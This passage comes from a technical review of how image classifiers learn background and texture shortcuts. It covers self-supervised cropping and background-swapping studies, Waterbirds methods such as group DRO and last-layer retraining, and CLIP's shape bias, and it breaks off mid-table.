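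This raised MoCo-v2's score on the crowded scenes from 49.8 to 58.6, closing about half of the gap with the network trained with labels. On ImageNet it raised accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.0%, as one would expect if the problem lies mainly in crowded scenes.

In *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*, Mo, Kang and colleagues use the contrastive network itself to find the objects. They first train it with ordinary random crops. Their method, ContraCAM, then calculates which regions of a photograph do most to distinguish it from other photographs, covers those regions, and repeats the calculation to find more objects. The researchers draw boxes around the regions and train a new network from scratch, taking both crops of each pair from the same box. Crops of a giraffe and a zebra in separate boxes can no longer form a positive pair.

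They trained ResNet-50s on COCO and compared these boxes with COCO's hand-drawn ones. The table shows accuracy in percent on three collections of photographs and on ImageNet-9's original test images. The last row shows a detection score on COCO after the whole network was trained further.

| Test | MoCo-v2, random crops | ContraCAM boxes | Hand-drawn boxes | BYOL, random crops | ContraCAM boxes | Hand-drawn boxes |
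|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 53.3 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 51.8 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| Flowers | 72.1 | 77.3 | 75.1 | 73.8 | 77.8 | 78.0 |
| Pets | 59.3 | 61.0 | 57.7 | 60.7 | 61.3 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 86.7 |
| COCO detection | 36.3 | 36.6 | 35.7 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 35.1 |

Mo and colleagues report that cropping around hand-drawn boxes "often harms contrastive learning". In their table, the boxes lowered MoCo-v2's scores on pets, ImageNet-9 and detection, but raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 by almost 10 points. They attribute the harm to small objects in the boxes that are hard to tell apart from the negatives. The BYOL results fit this explanation, since BYOL has no negatives and the boxes did not noticeably lower any of its scores.

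Mishra and colleagues report two scores for MoCo-v2 with crops from hand-drawn boxes, 45.3 in one table and 58.9 in another, so it is unclear from their paper whether tight crops help. Enlarging the box for one of the two crops raised the score from 58.9 to 60.2, which suggests that a little context is useful.

Cropping around an object also makes it larger in the picture, which may account for part of the gains. Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Cortical Magnification Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, enlarged the centre of video frames to imitate human vision and trained networks to give consecutive frames similar features. For a ResNet-18 trained with a contrastive loss, this raised accuracy from 60.8% to 63.4% on videos of hand-held objects. Accuracy also rose from 94.6% to 95.5% for objects on a black background, which has no distracting detail. That increase is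 smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is only weak evidence that enlarging the object helps in itself.

### Removing and swapping backgrounds

Changing the background addresses the problem more directly, because the network can then no longer match two crops by their sand. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos tested three ways of doing this in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*. They separated objects from backgrounds with a saliency detector, a program that marks the part of a picture that stands out, and trained it without human annotations. They then altered between 5% and 25% of the crops, depending on the method:

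- Removal replaces the background with plain grey.
- Randomization replaces it with the background of another photograph.
- Swapping, which needs negatives, randomizes backgrounds and also adds a negative with the same background as the crop under comparison. The area of the object in this negative contains part of a different photograph.

In the beach example, swapping might put the dog on a street in one crop and add a negative that has the original sand but no dog. A network that matches pictures by their sand would then wrongly choose the negative, whereas randomization would only make the sand useless for matching.

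All three methods raised accuracy on ImageNet. Swapping raised MoCo-v2 from 67.7% to 69.5%, and randomization raised BYOL from 72.7% to 73.9%. With longer training, either removal or randomization raised SwAV from 74.9% to 76.1%, almost matching a network trained with labels (76.4%). Gains were larger when the final classifier had few labels to learn from. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, swapping raised MoCo-v2 from 52.0% to 56.0%.

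The effect on ImageNet-9 was greater. The table shows accuracy with matching (Mixed-Same) and random (Mixed-Rand) backgrounds after the shorter training runs.

| Network | Backgrounds in training | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | Unchanged | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| MoCo-v2 | Unchanged | 81.8% | 70.7% | 11.1 |
| MoCo-v2 | Removed | 84.0% | 76.3% | 7.7 |
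| MoCo-v2 | Swapped | 87.9% | 84.1% | 3.8 |
| BYOL | Unchanged | 86.2% | 79.6% | 6.6 |
| BYOL | Randomized | 90.1% | 85.5% | 4.6 |
| SwAV | Unchanged | 82.2% | 71.3% | 10.9 |
| SwAV | Randomized | 86.3% | 77.0% | 9.3 |

Swapping backgrounds raised MoCo-v2's accuracy by 13.4 points on random backgrounds and by 6.1 on matching ones. The second gain may have come partly from training on pasted pictures whose holes were filled in the same way as those in ImageNet-9. The gap between the two accuracies shrank by 7.3 points, which is better evidence than either gain that the network relied less on backgrounds. Longer training without swapping lowered MoCo-v2's gap only to 10.0 points and raised BYOL's from 6.6 to 9.1.

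Mo and colleagues also mixed in other backgrounds, using ContraCAM to find the objects. For MoCo-v2 with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-9's original training set, this cut the gap from 20.6 points to 17.2. Exact hand-made outlines cut it to 12.5, so the quality of the outlines probably limited their method. Ryali and colleagues, by contrast, gained almost nothing on ImageNet from a better saliency detector.

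Changing backgrounds lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.5 points on Places-205, where the task is to recognise scenes, and did not improve ImageNet accuracy when the network trained with labels. Ryali and colleagues suggest that changing backgrounds helps most when training compares images, because the background is then an easy way to match them. Their result for training with labels concerns accuracy on ordinary photographs. Xiao and colleagues found that random backgrounds can almost eliminate the background gap of a network trained with labels without improving that accuracy.

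### Why crops without the object are not the whole problem

When Ryali and colleagues replaced MoCo-v2's random crops with a fixed centre crop, its accuracy fell from 67.7% to 26.8%, even though most objects in ImageNet are central and random crops sometimes miss them. Two centre crops of one photograph show the same scene, apart from changes such as altered colours, so the network can match them by almost any detail without learning what a dog looks like.

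With centre crops, swapping backgrounds raised accuracy to 49.6%. Random crops therefore seem to help partly by making backgrounds harder to match, even though they also pair crops of dogs with crops of sand. They must have other benefits too, because accuracy reached 69.2% when random crops were combined with equally frequent swaps.

The researchers then required every crop to contain at least 10% of the foreground. With backgrounds swapped in 10% of crops, this raised accuracy from 69.2% to 69.7%. With swaps in 20%, it made almost no difference (69.7% and 69.8%). This suggests that crops without the object do little further harm once swaps are frequent enough. The reason may be that two crops that both show the dog can also both show sand, and swapping backgrounds removes that shortcut while requiring the dog to be present does not. These comparisons do not show what the requirement would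 achieve without swaps.

Mishra and colleagues found something similar on their crowded scenes when they varied the minimum crop area for MoCo-v2:

| Minimum crop area | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| 5% | 43.1 |
| 10% | 46.1 |
| 20% | 49.8 |
| 40% | 45.6 |
| 60% | 37.6 |
| 80% | 26.5 |

Crops covering at least 80% of a picture gave by far the worst result, even though they rarely miss an object completely. The best setting was a compromise between crops with too little in common and crops that are nearly identical.

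In *Beyond Instance Consistency*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the case of the dog and the sand directly. They used hand-drawn boxes to control what each crop showed, trained MoCo-v2 on the resulting pairs, and then trained the network further to detect objects in Pascal VOC.

| Pairs in training | Detection score, trained on COCO | Detection score, trained on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
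| Ordinary random crops | 73.3 | 73.9 |
| Crops that do not overlap | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| An object and a background | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Two backgrounds | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| Crops of different photographs | 70.5 | 70.0 |

In the detection test, pairing an object with a background worked slightly better than ordinary random cropping, and so did pairing two backgrounds. This test is not very sensitive, since even pairs from unrelated photographs scored within four points of ordinary crops. But the three controlled kinds of pair from one photograph also beat ordinary crops at classification. Models trained on COCO reached between 71.8% and 76.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with these pairs, compared with 70.9% with ordinary crops and 32.7% with pairs from different photographs.

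Some of the "background" crops probably contained objects. Qin and colleagues counted a crop as background if its intersection over union with every object's box was below 0.1. A crop that covers 20% of the picture counts as background even if it contains a whole object, as long as the object covers less than 2% of the picture. The tests also measure how useful the features are in general, and context is often useful, so they do not show whether the network would recognise a dog away from the beach.

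### Learning which objects appear together

During training, a self-supervised network usually has a few extra layers on top, called the projection head, and the loss compares their outputs for the two crops. Developers normally discard the head after training and keep the rest of the network, called the backbone. Part of the association between dogs and sand may end up in the head and be discarded with it.

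Aubret and colleagues looked for such associations in both the backbone and the head. They cut single objects out of photographs to remove all context, and measured how similar the features of different categories were. They then compared these similarities with how often the categories appear together in COCO, using a rank correlation on which 0 means no relationship and 100 means perfect agreement. For a BYOL network, the correlation was 3.5 at the end of the backbone and 22.3 in the best layer of the head. For DINO, another self-supervised method, the correlations were 9.0 and 33.4.

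The separation between backbone and head is incomplete. With a larger set of 1,002 categories, the correlation was between 37 and 44 in the backbones, and in four of the five networks it was at most five points higher in the head. The backbone features, which developers keep, therefore also reflect which objects appear together.

Aubret and colleagues argue that learning these associations helps a network recognise categories. They divided ImageNet's classes at random into 300 small groups and, in 30% of pairs, replaced one crop with a crop of a photograph from another class in the same group. Accuracy rose by up to 5.5 points, but it fell when they mixed classes more often. Part of the gain may have come from the labels, because they used them to form the groups. By repeatedly pairing the same few classes, they gave the network some information about which photographs belong together that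 ordinary random crops do not supply.

Other evidence shows that crops can be useful even when they often miss the object. In *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025), random cropping was the most effective standard augmentation for two tasks that depend on recognising objects in scans. Many methods also use multi-crop, which adds several small crops to the two large ones. According to *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026), multi-crop improves MoCo, SwAV and DINO but lowers the accuracy of BYOL with a small vision transformer from 71.4% to 64.8%. The paper attributes the drop to BYOL's use of the same layers for predictions from both large and small crops, and fixes it by giving each crop size its own layers.

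Small crops may still strengthen the preference for texture. Ryali and colleagues measured a shape bias of 17.0% for SwAV with multi-crop and 27.4% for a version without it, though the two versions also differed in training length.

Some newer methods change which images the network compares. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) extends background swapping by using an image generator to create new backgrounds for an object. Each positive pair then shows the same object in two different scenes.

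*Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) keeps the original background but compares individual patches, using only those that appear in both crops. It matches a patch of the dog with the same patch in the other crop, never with sand elsewhere in the photograph. Because the two crops surround that patch with different parts of the scene, the network learns features that depend less on context. Similar methods hide some patches, but this one worked well with cropping alone.

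## Waterbirds: training methods that target the background

When developers have labels, they can reduce reliance on backgrounds by giving some training images more weight, retraining part of the network, or changing the pictures. Researchers usually compare these methods on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto scenes of land or water. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

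### Four groups of birds

Sagawa and colleagues took the birds from an image collection that includes their exact outlines. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as "waterbird" and all other species as "landbird". They pasted each bird onto a photograph of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have a matching background. In the validation and test sets, half of each type are on land and half on water, so the background does not predict the label.

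Bird type and background together define four groups. The last column shows the test accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, as reported in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
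| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies, here 72.6%. The average looks much better because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set:

0.730 × 99.3 + 0.038 × 73.3 + 0.012 × 72.6 + 0.220 × 96.3 = 97.3

Waterbirds on land contribute so little to the weighted average that a network could misclassify all of them and still score 96.5%. A network that used only the background would average 95%, with a worst-group accuracy of zero. Without the weighting, the ordinary network's accuracy on the test set would be about 86%. Average accuracies from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers weight the groups the same way.

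### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, and most of those images reward the use of the background. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of the group that is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of L(g, θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and L(g, θ) is the average loss over the training images in group g. To put this into practice, the training program gives each group a weight q, and the four weights add up to 1. At each step it does the following:

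1. Draw a training image and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of the image's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all four weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the network by gradient descent, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose η is 0.01 and waterbirds on land have a loss of 2. Each image from this group then multiplies the group's weight by about 1.02 before rescaling, while images from groups with a loss near zero barely change their groups' weights. Over many steps, the group with the highest loss gains more influence on the network.

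This can fail with a large network, which can fit every training image. The loss is then close to zero in all four groups, so there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used strong regularization, which keeps the network from fitting the training set perfectly. They either raised the usual penalty on large weights 10,000-fold or stopped training after one pass through the data. The table shows accuracy for the worst group on the training and test sets.

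| Regularization | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| One pass only | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

When regularization keeps a network from fitting every image, ordinary training loses accuracy on the rarest ones, which further lowers its worst-group accuracy. Group DRO prevents this. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points even with standard regularization. Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brings no improvement without strong regularization, which was true for their face dataset, where group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1%, but not for Waterbirds.

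Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The change raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

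After a wider search for good settings, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% with group DRO and 63.7% with ordinary training, while average accuracy was lower with group DRO, at 93.5% rather than 97.0%. Much of the worst-group gain does not depend on the min-max objective, since drawing training images equally often from all four groups gave 88.0%. But on a task with pairs of sentences, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO did 11 points better than ordinary training.

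### Learning from a first network's mistakes

Group DRO needs to know the background type of every training image. Liu and colleagues avoid this with Just Train Twice, which works in two stages:

1. Train an ordinary network for a limited time and list the training images it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network on all the images, but repeat each listed image λ times in every pass.

A network stopped early should have learned the easy rule, so it should mostly misclassify images that break that rule. On Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% but lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3%.

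The first network misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but according to the published ratios, these were only 19% of its mistakes. Another 27% were landbirds on water, and 53% were waterbirds on water, whose background matches their label. Liu and colleagues suggest the network gets these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class, at 23% of the training set. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the list of mistakes, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. Just Train Twice therefore corrects two imbalances, one between backgrounds and one between classes. Replacing each image on the list with a random image from its group still gave a worst-group accuracy of 86%, so the individual images matter little.

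Rare classes may also be more prone to shortcuts. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a network trained on equally common classes with one trained on classes of very unequal frequency. Maps of the image regions that supported each prediction agreed well between the two networks for common classes, but much less for rare ones. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts, because when a class has only a few photographs, they often share the same surroundings. This evidence is indirect, since the maps could also differ because the network learned the rare classes poorly.

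Just Train Twice still needs some images with known backgrounds. Developers have to choose λ and the length of the first stage, and Liu and colleagues chose both by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Choosing by average accuracy instead gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.5%, lower than with ordinary training. This set can be small. With about 120 validation images the method still reached 86.9%, but with half as many it fell to 76.0%.

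### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of features from earlier layers. A network could therefore fail on waterbirds on land because it lacks good features for birds, or because it gives those features too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) distinguished these cases in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained ResNet-50s on several versions of Waterbirds and also tested them on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

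| Training images | Test with backgrounds | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching backgrounds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching backgrounds | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching backgrounds | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained only on images with matching backgrounds did very badly on the ordinary test. On images without backgrounds, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. It had evidently learned the features it needed but relied on the background when one was available.

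These networks began with weights trained on ImageNet, which has many classes of birds, so the good features may not have come from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which served as the shortcut, and the bottom half showed a harder digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the top always matched the label, the networks ignored the bottom and scored 0% on the worst group, but a simple classifier trained on their features could identify the digits and clothing accurately. For vehicles, this worked well only if the top half sometimes didn't match the label in training, so a strong enough shortcut can keep a network from learning the object properly.

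The remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting, leaves the features alone:

1. Train a network on all the training images in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Collect a small set of other images with equally many from each group. For Waterbirds, these come from the validation set.
4. Train a new last layer on this set, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.

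Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the last two steps ten times with different balanced sets and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO's 91.4%, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method has less effect on reliance on texture. Retraining the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% when the whole network was trained on those images.

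*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examines what remains of the shortcut. The researchers repeated the experiment on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions. In the lesion training set, 46% of the benign cases had a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. For the tests, the researchers added patches to some malignant images.

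| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy on skin lesions rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the worst group. The retrained network was also much more accurate on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without one, so the patch still seems to have affected its predictions.

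The features may explain this. Some responded only to the lesion and some only to patches or other irrelevant details, and retraining could keep the first kind and drop the second. Others responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when one was present. The new last layer kept some of these mixed features, and no choice of weights can separate the two cues within a single feature. Le and colleagues caution that the maps they used to inspect the features may be inaccurate.

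### Swapping backgrounds automatically

All these methods depend on images in which the background does not match the label. If a collection has none, the labels fit the background as well as the animal, as in the example of cows and camels. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) supply the missing information in another form with *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. Their method, AutoBackSwap, needs to know where the object is in a few hundred pictures:

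1. A person divides each of 287 training images into a 16-by-16 grid and marks the squares that contain the bird. This took one annotator a little over four hours.
2. A small second network learns from these grids to find the bird, then does so in all the training images.
3. The program cuts out each bird. It uses a strict threshold to extract the bird, so that little background comes with it, and a looser one to remove it from the scene, so that no part of it stays behind.
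4. An image generator fills the holes in the backgrounds.
5. During training, the program rotates, rescales and shifts each bird at random and pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

The last step does not require background labels. Since most waterbird photographs show water, picking the class at random gives roughly equal numbers of water and land scenes.

Roder and Schweighofer tested the method on the full training set and on a version without the 240 mismatched images. One rival method, by Chang and colleagues, also changes foregrounds and backgrounds but uses the exact outline of every bird. Average accuracy here is unweighted.

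| Method | Worst group, full set | Average, full set | Worst group, no mismatches | Average, no mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 87.4% | 15.9% | 61.5% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 94.8% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
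| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

Without mismatched images, AutoBackSwap lost less than one point, while group DRO and last-layer retraining fell below ordinary training. With a vision transformer, AutoBackSwap scored 89.8% on the worst group, and the next-best method scored 45.5%. The ordinary networks relied on the background even though they were trained with random resized crops.

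Two details make the rival methods look weaker than they are. Group DRO scored 91.4% in the original paper but only 82.2% in Roder and Schweighofer's tests, perhaps because they decided when to stop training by average accuracy. Last-layer retraining probably collapsed because it lacked a balanced set rather than good features. Kirichenko and colleagues found those features even in networks that had never seen a mismatched image.

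Waterbirds also suits AutoBackSwap particularly well, because its test images are themselves birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The other two test collections are computer-generated. One of them, Spawrious, shows four dog breeds in six kinds of scenery. AutoBackSwap had the best worst-group accuracy of the trained methods in four of its six settings, but in the easiest setting it scored 88.9%, about the same as ordinary training. None of these tests measures how the method affects accuracy on ordinary photographs. That accuracy fell by almost 13 points when Xiao and colleagues trained on ImageNet-9 images with randomized backgrounds.

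The quality of the filled-in backgrounds matters little. Filling the holes with the average colour of the remaining background lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Covering the whole bird with the mask matters more. Masks that included too much background did little harm, but masks that missed parts of the bird lowered accuracy sharply, probably because those parts stayed in the backgrounds.

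### What each method needs to know

The methods differ more in the information they require than in their best scores. The scores in this table come from each method's own paper.

| Method | Information about training images | Information about other images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Background type of all 4,795 | Background types, to choose settings | 91.4% |
| Just Train Twice | None | Background types, to choose settings | 86.7% |
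| Last-layer retraining | None | Background types, to choose settings and train the last layer | 92.9% |
| AutoBackSwap | Position of the bird in 287 | Background types, to choose settings | 93.0% |

Roder and Schweighofer chose AutoBackSwap's settings partly by worst-group accuracy on the validation set and kept them for the test without mismatched training images, so even that result depended on some mismatched images with known backgrounds. Every method requires someone to suspect first that the background is a problem, but the information about the shortcut does not have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues ran an experiment on hair colour in photographs of faces, where the shortcut was gender. Instead of gender, they gave group DRO a label for lipstick, along with four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% with ordinary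 training.

Some methods give up accuracy to make their decisions easier to check. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that adds up evidence from separate regions of a picture and labels each region with the concepts it detects there. It scored 72.0% on the worst group, against 65.1% for the best earlier classifier of this type in the paper's comparison. That is no better than an ordinary ResNet-50 in several of the studies above, but a user can see when the water has contributed to the answer.

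### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Waterbirds has one deliberate shortcut, but ordinary photographs can have several. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, cites a finding by Li and colleagues that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on others. Their paper on image classifiers, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), introduced two test collections, UrbanCars and ImageNet-W. In UrbanCars, both the background and a second object predict the type of car. ImageNet-W adds a watermark to ImageNet photographs.

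An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier needs four units of evidence to be confident, and gets two from the water, one from reeds beside the bird and one from the bird. A training method then makes the water useless as evidence. The loss rises, and gradient descent strengthens the other two cues until the total is back to four. If reeds are easier to detect than the shape of a beak, the classifier may end up with 2.5 units from the reeds and 1.5 from the bird. It relies on the bird more than before, but is worse at recognising waterbirds without reeds beside them.

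Roder and Schweighofer's results with heavy augmentation may be related. They blended pictures, pasted pieces of one picture into another and distorted colours. When the training set had no mismatched images, this cut worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. They suspect that the augmentation made the network rely more on backgrounds, but they did not test this.

Methods based on groups also have difficulty with several shortcuts, because each two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups. Suppose Waterbirds had a second shortcut that also matched the label in 95% of images, independently of the background. Of the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set, only about three (1,113 × 0.05 × 0.05) would have neither cue matching the label. Group DRO would have to learn from those three images. It would also have no groups for a shortcut that nobody had noticed.

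### Keeping the background as evidence

A network that ignores backgrounds also loses useful information. If a bird is too blurred to identify, the water around it is good evidence that it is a waterbird, as long as birds appear in their usual places. Part of this loss appears in Sagawa and colleagues' averages, which assume that 95% of backgrounds match the bird. Group DRO's average accuracy was 3.5 points lower than that of ordinary training. Whether water is a shortcut or legitimate evidence therefore depends on where people will use the classifier.

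Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* that research on shortcuts has neglected how background can help recognition. One of their examples is a dog that is hard to identify without its owners in the picture. They also cite a study by Taesiri and colleagues, in which a classifier trained on backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained on objects got wrong.

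Their method, RCOR, makes separate predictions for the object and for the whole picture. A general-purpose detector first proposes boxes and gives each a score w for how likely it is to contain an object. A classifier then predicts a class for each box and for the whole picture, with a confidence p. RCOR picks the box with the highest w × p and uses its prediction if

w(box) × p(box) > w(top) × p(whole picture)

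where w(top) is the highest object score of any box. Otherwise it uses the prediction for the whole picture. For example, suppose there is one box, with w = 0.6, and the classifier is 70% confident about the whole picture. If it is 90% confident about the box, the values are 0.54 and 0.42, and the box decides. If the bird is blurred and the confidence for the box is only 40%, the values are 0.24 and 0.42, and the whole picture decides.

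Janouskova and colleagues tested this with a ConvNeXt V2 network trained on ImageNet, without further training. Hard ImageNet contains classes whose objects and backgrounds are closely linked, and ObjectNet shows objects with deliberately varied backgrounds and viewpoints. The last column is a control in which the network receives only the centre of the picture.

| Test | Whole picture | Object box | RCOR | Centre crop |
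|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Animals, common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| Animals, rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% | 13.8% |

RCOR was at least as accurate as the whole-picture prediction on all six tests, and it avoided the losses that came from using only the box. On ObjectNet and on animals with rare backgrounds, the control, a plain centre crop, did almost as well, so most of the improvement there may come from enlarging the object. Finding the object was clearly better than cropping the centre only on ImageNet-A. Janouskova and colleagues also acknowledge that combining any two predictions tends to raise accuracy somewhat.

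Janouskova and colleagues attribute the drop from 81.3% to 76.4% on Hard ImageNet mainly to boxes around the wrong object, rather than to the network needing the background. When they specified which class the detector should find, the combined method did better than using the whole picture alone.

The clearest evidence that context helps comes from FungiTastic, a collection of photographs of fungi, whose species often grow in particular surroundings. A network scored 47.6% on whole pictures, 45.0% when trained and tested on boxes, and 48.2% when RCOR combined the two. The detector was also less precise on fungi, so missing context may not explain the whole drop.

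When backgrounds are misleading, RCOR usually does worse than the box alone. With ResNet-50s on a corrected version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.5% for whole pictures, 92.1% for boxes and 91.4% for RCOR. On Spawrious, where the backgrounds seen in training mislead the network at test time, a ConvNeXt V2 scored 37.9% on whole pictures, 94.3% on boxes and 83.0% with RCOR. RCOR uses the whole picture when the classifier is confident about it, but a classifier that has learned a shortcut can be confident even when it is wrong.

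## Larger models trained on images and captions

The classifiers discussed so far mostly learned from images with class labels or from images alone. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned from about 400 million images paired with text. On tests of reliance on texture, CLIP's results are closer to people's than those of ordinary ImageNet networks are. Unusual backgrounds still lower its accuracy, and researchers disagree about how much of the drop is due to the background itself.

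### How CLIP and chat models classify

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Training uses a contrastive loss like the one for pairs of crops, except that it pairs each picture with its caption and uses the captions of other pictures as negatives.

To classify a photograph, a developer writes a sentence such as "A photo of zebra." for every class. CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the photograph's list and each sentence's list, then picks the class whose sentence is most similar. The developer needs no labelled training pictures and can change the classes by changing the sentences.

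Models can learn shortcuts from captions just as they can from class labels. If most pictures with "polar bear" in the caption show snow, a model can use snow as evidence for that caption.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested chat models that accept pictures. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and most use the image half of CLIP with its weights frozen. A small connecting network converts the image features into a form that a large language model can process together with the user's question to write an answer. The question can therefore affect which features matter, whereas CLIP compares the picture with fixed sentences.

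### Texture and shape in CLIP

In 2025, Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time and found that CLIP came closest to people. The table shows the share of accuracy kept by people and by three vision transformers with the same number of weights.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
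| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |

Burgert and colleagues suggest that training with captions makes a network's features more like people's, but captions can account for only part of the result. DeiT was trained without captions, and its score without local shape is 9.4 points above ViT's and only 2.8 below CLIP's.

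Kim and colleagues found something similar in 2026 with their separated cues. Three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, preferred shape to texture, but so did DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. On the older cue-conflict images, the OpenCLIP models showed no clear preference for either.

Size alone has not produced human-level shape bias either. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani and colleagues trained a transformer about 250 times as large as those in the table. A year later, Gavrikov and colleagues wrote that the only known models to match people's shape bias were classifiers built from image generators, which implies that the 22-billion-parameter transformer did not match it.

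### Asking a chat model to look at texture

Gavrikov and colleagues showed chat models the original cue-conflict images and asked, "Which option best describes the image?" The models chose from a lettered list of the 16 categories. The shares of answers below are calculated from the published shape bias and the share of images where the answer matched either cue.

| Chat model | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias |
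|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 53.3% | 18.9% | 73.8% |
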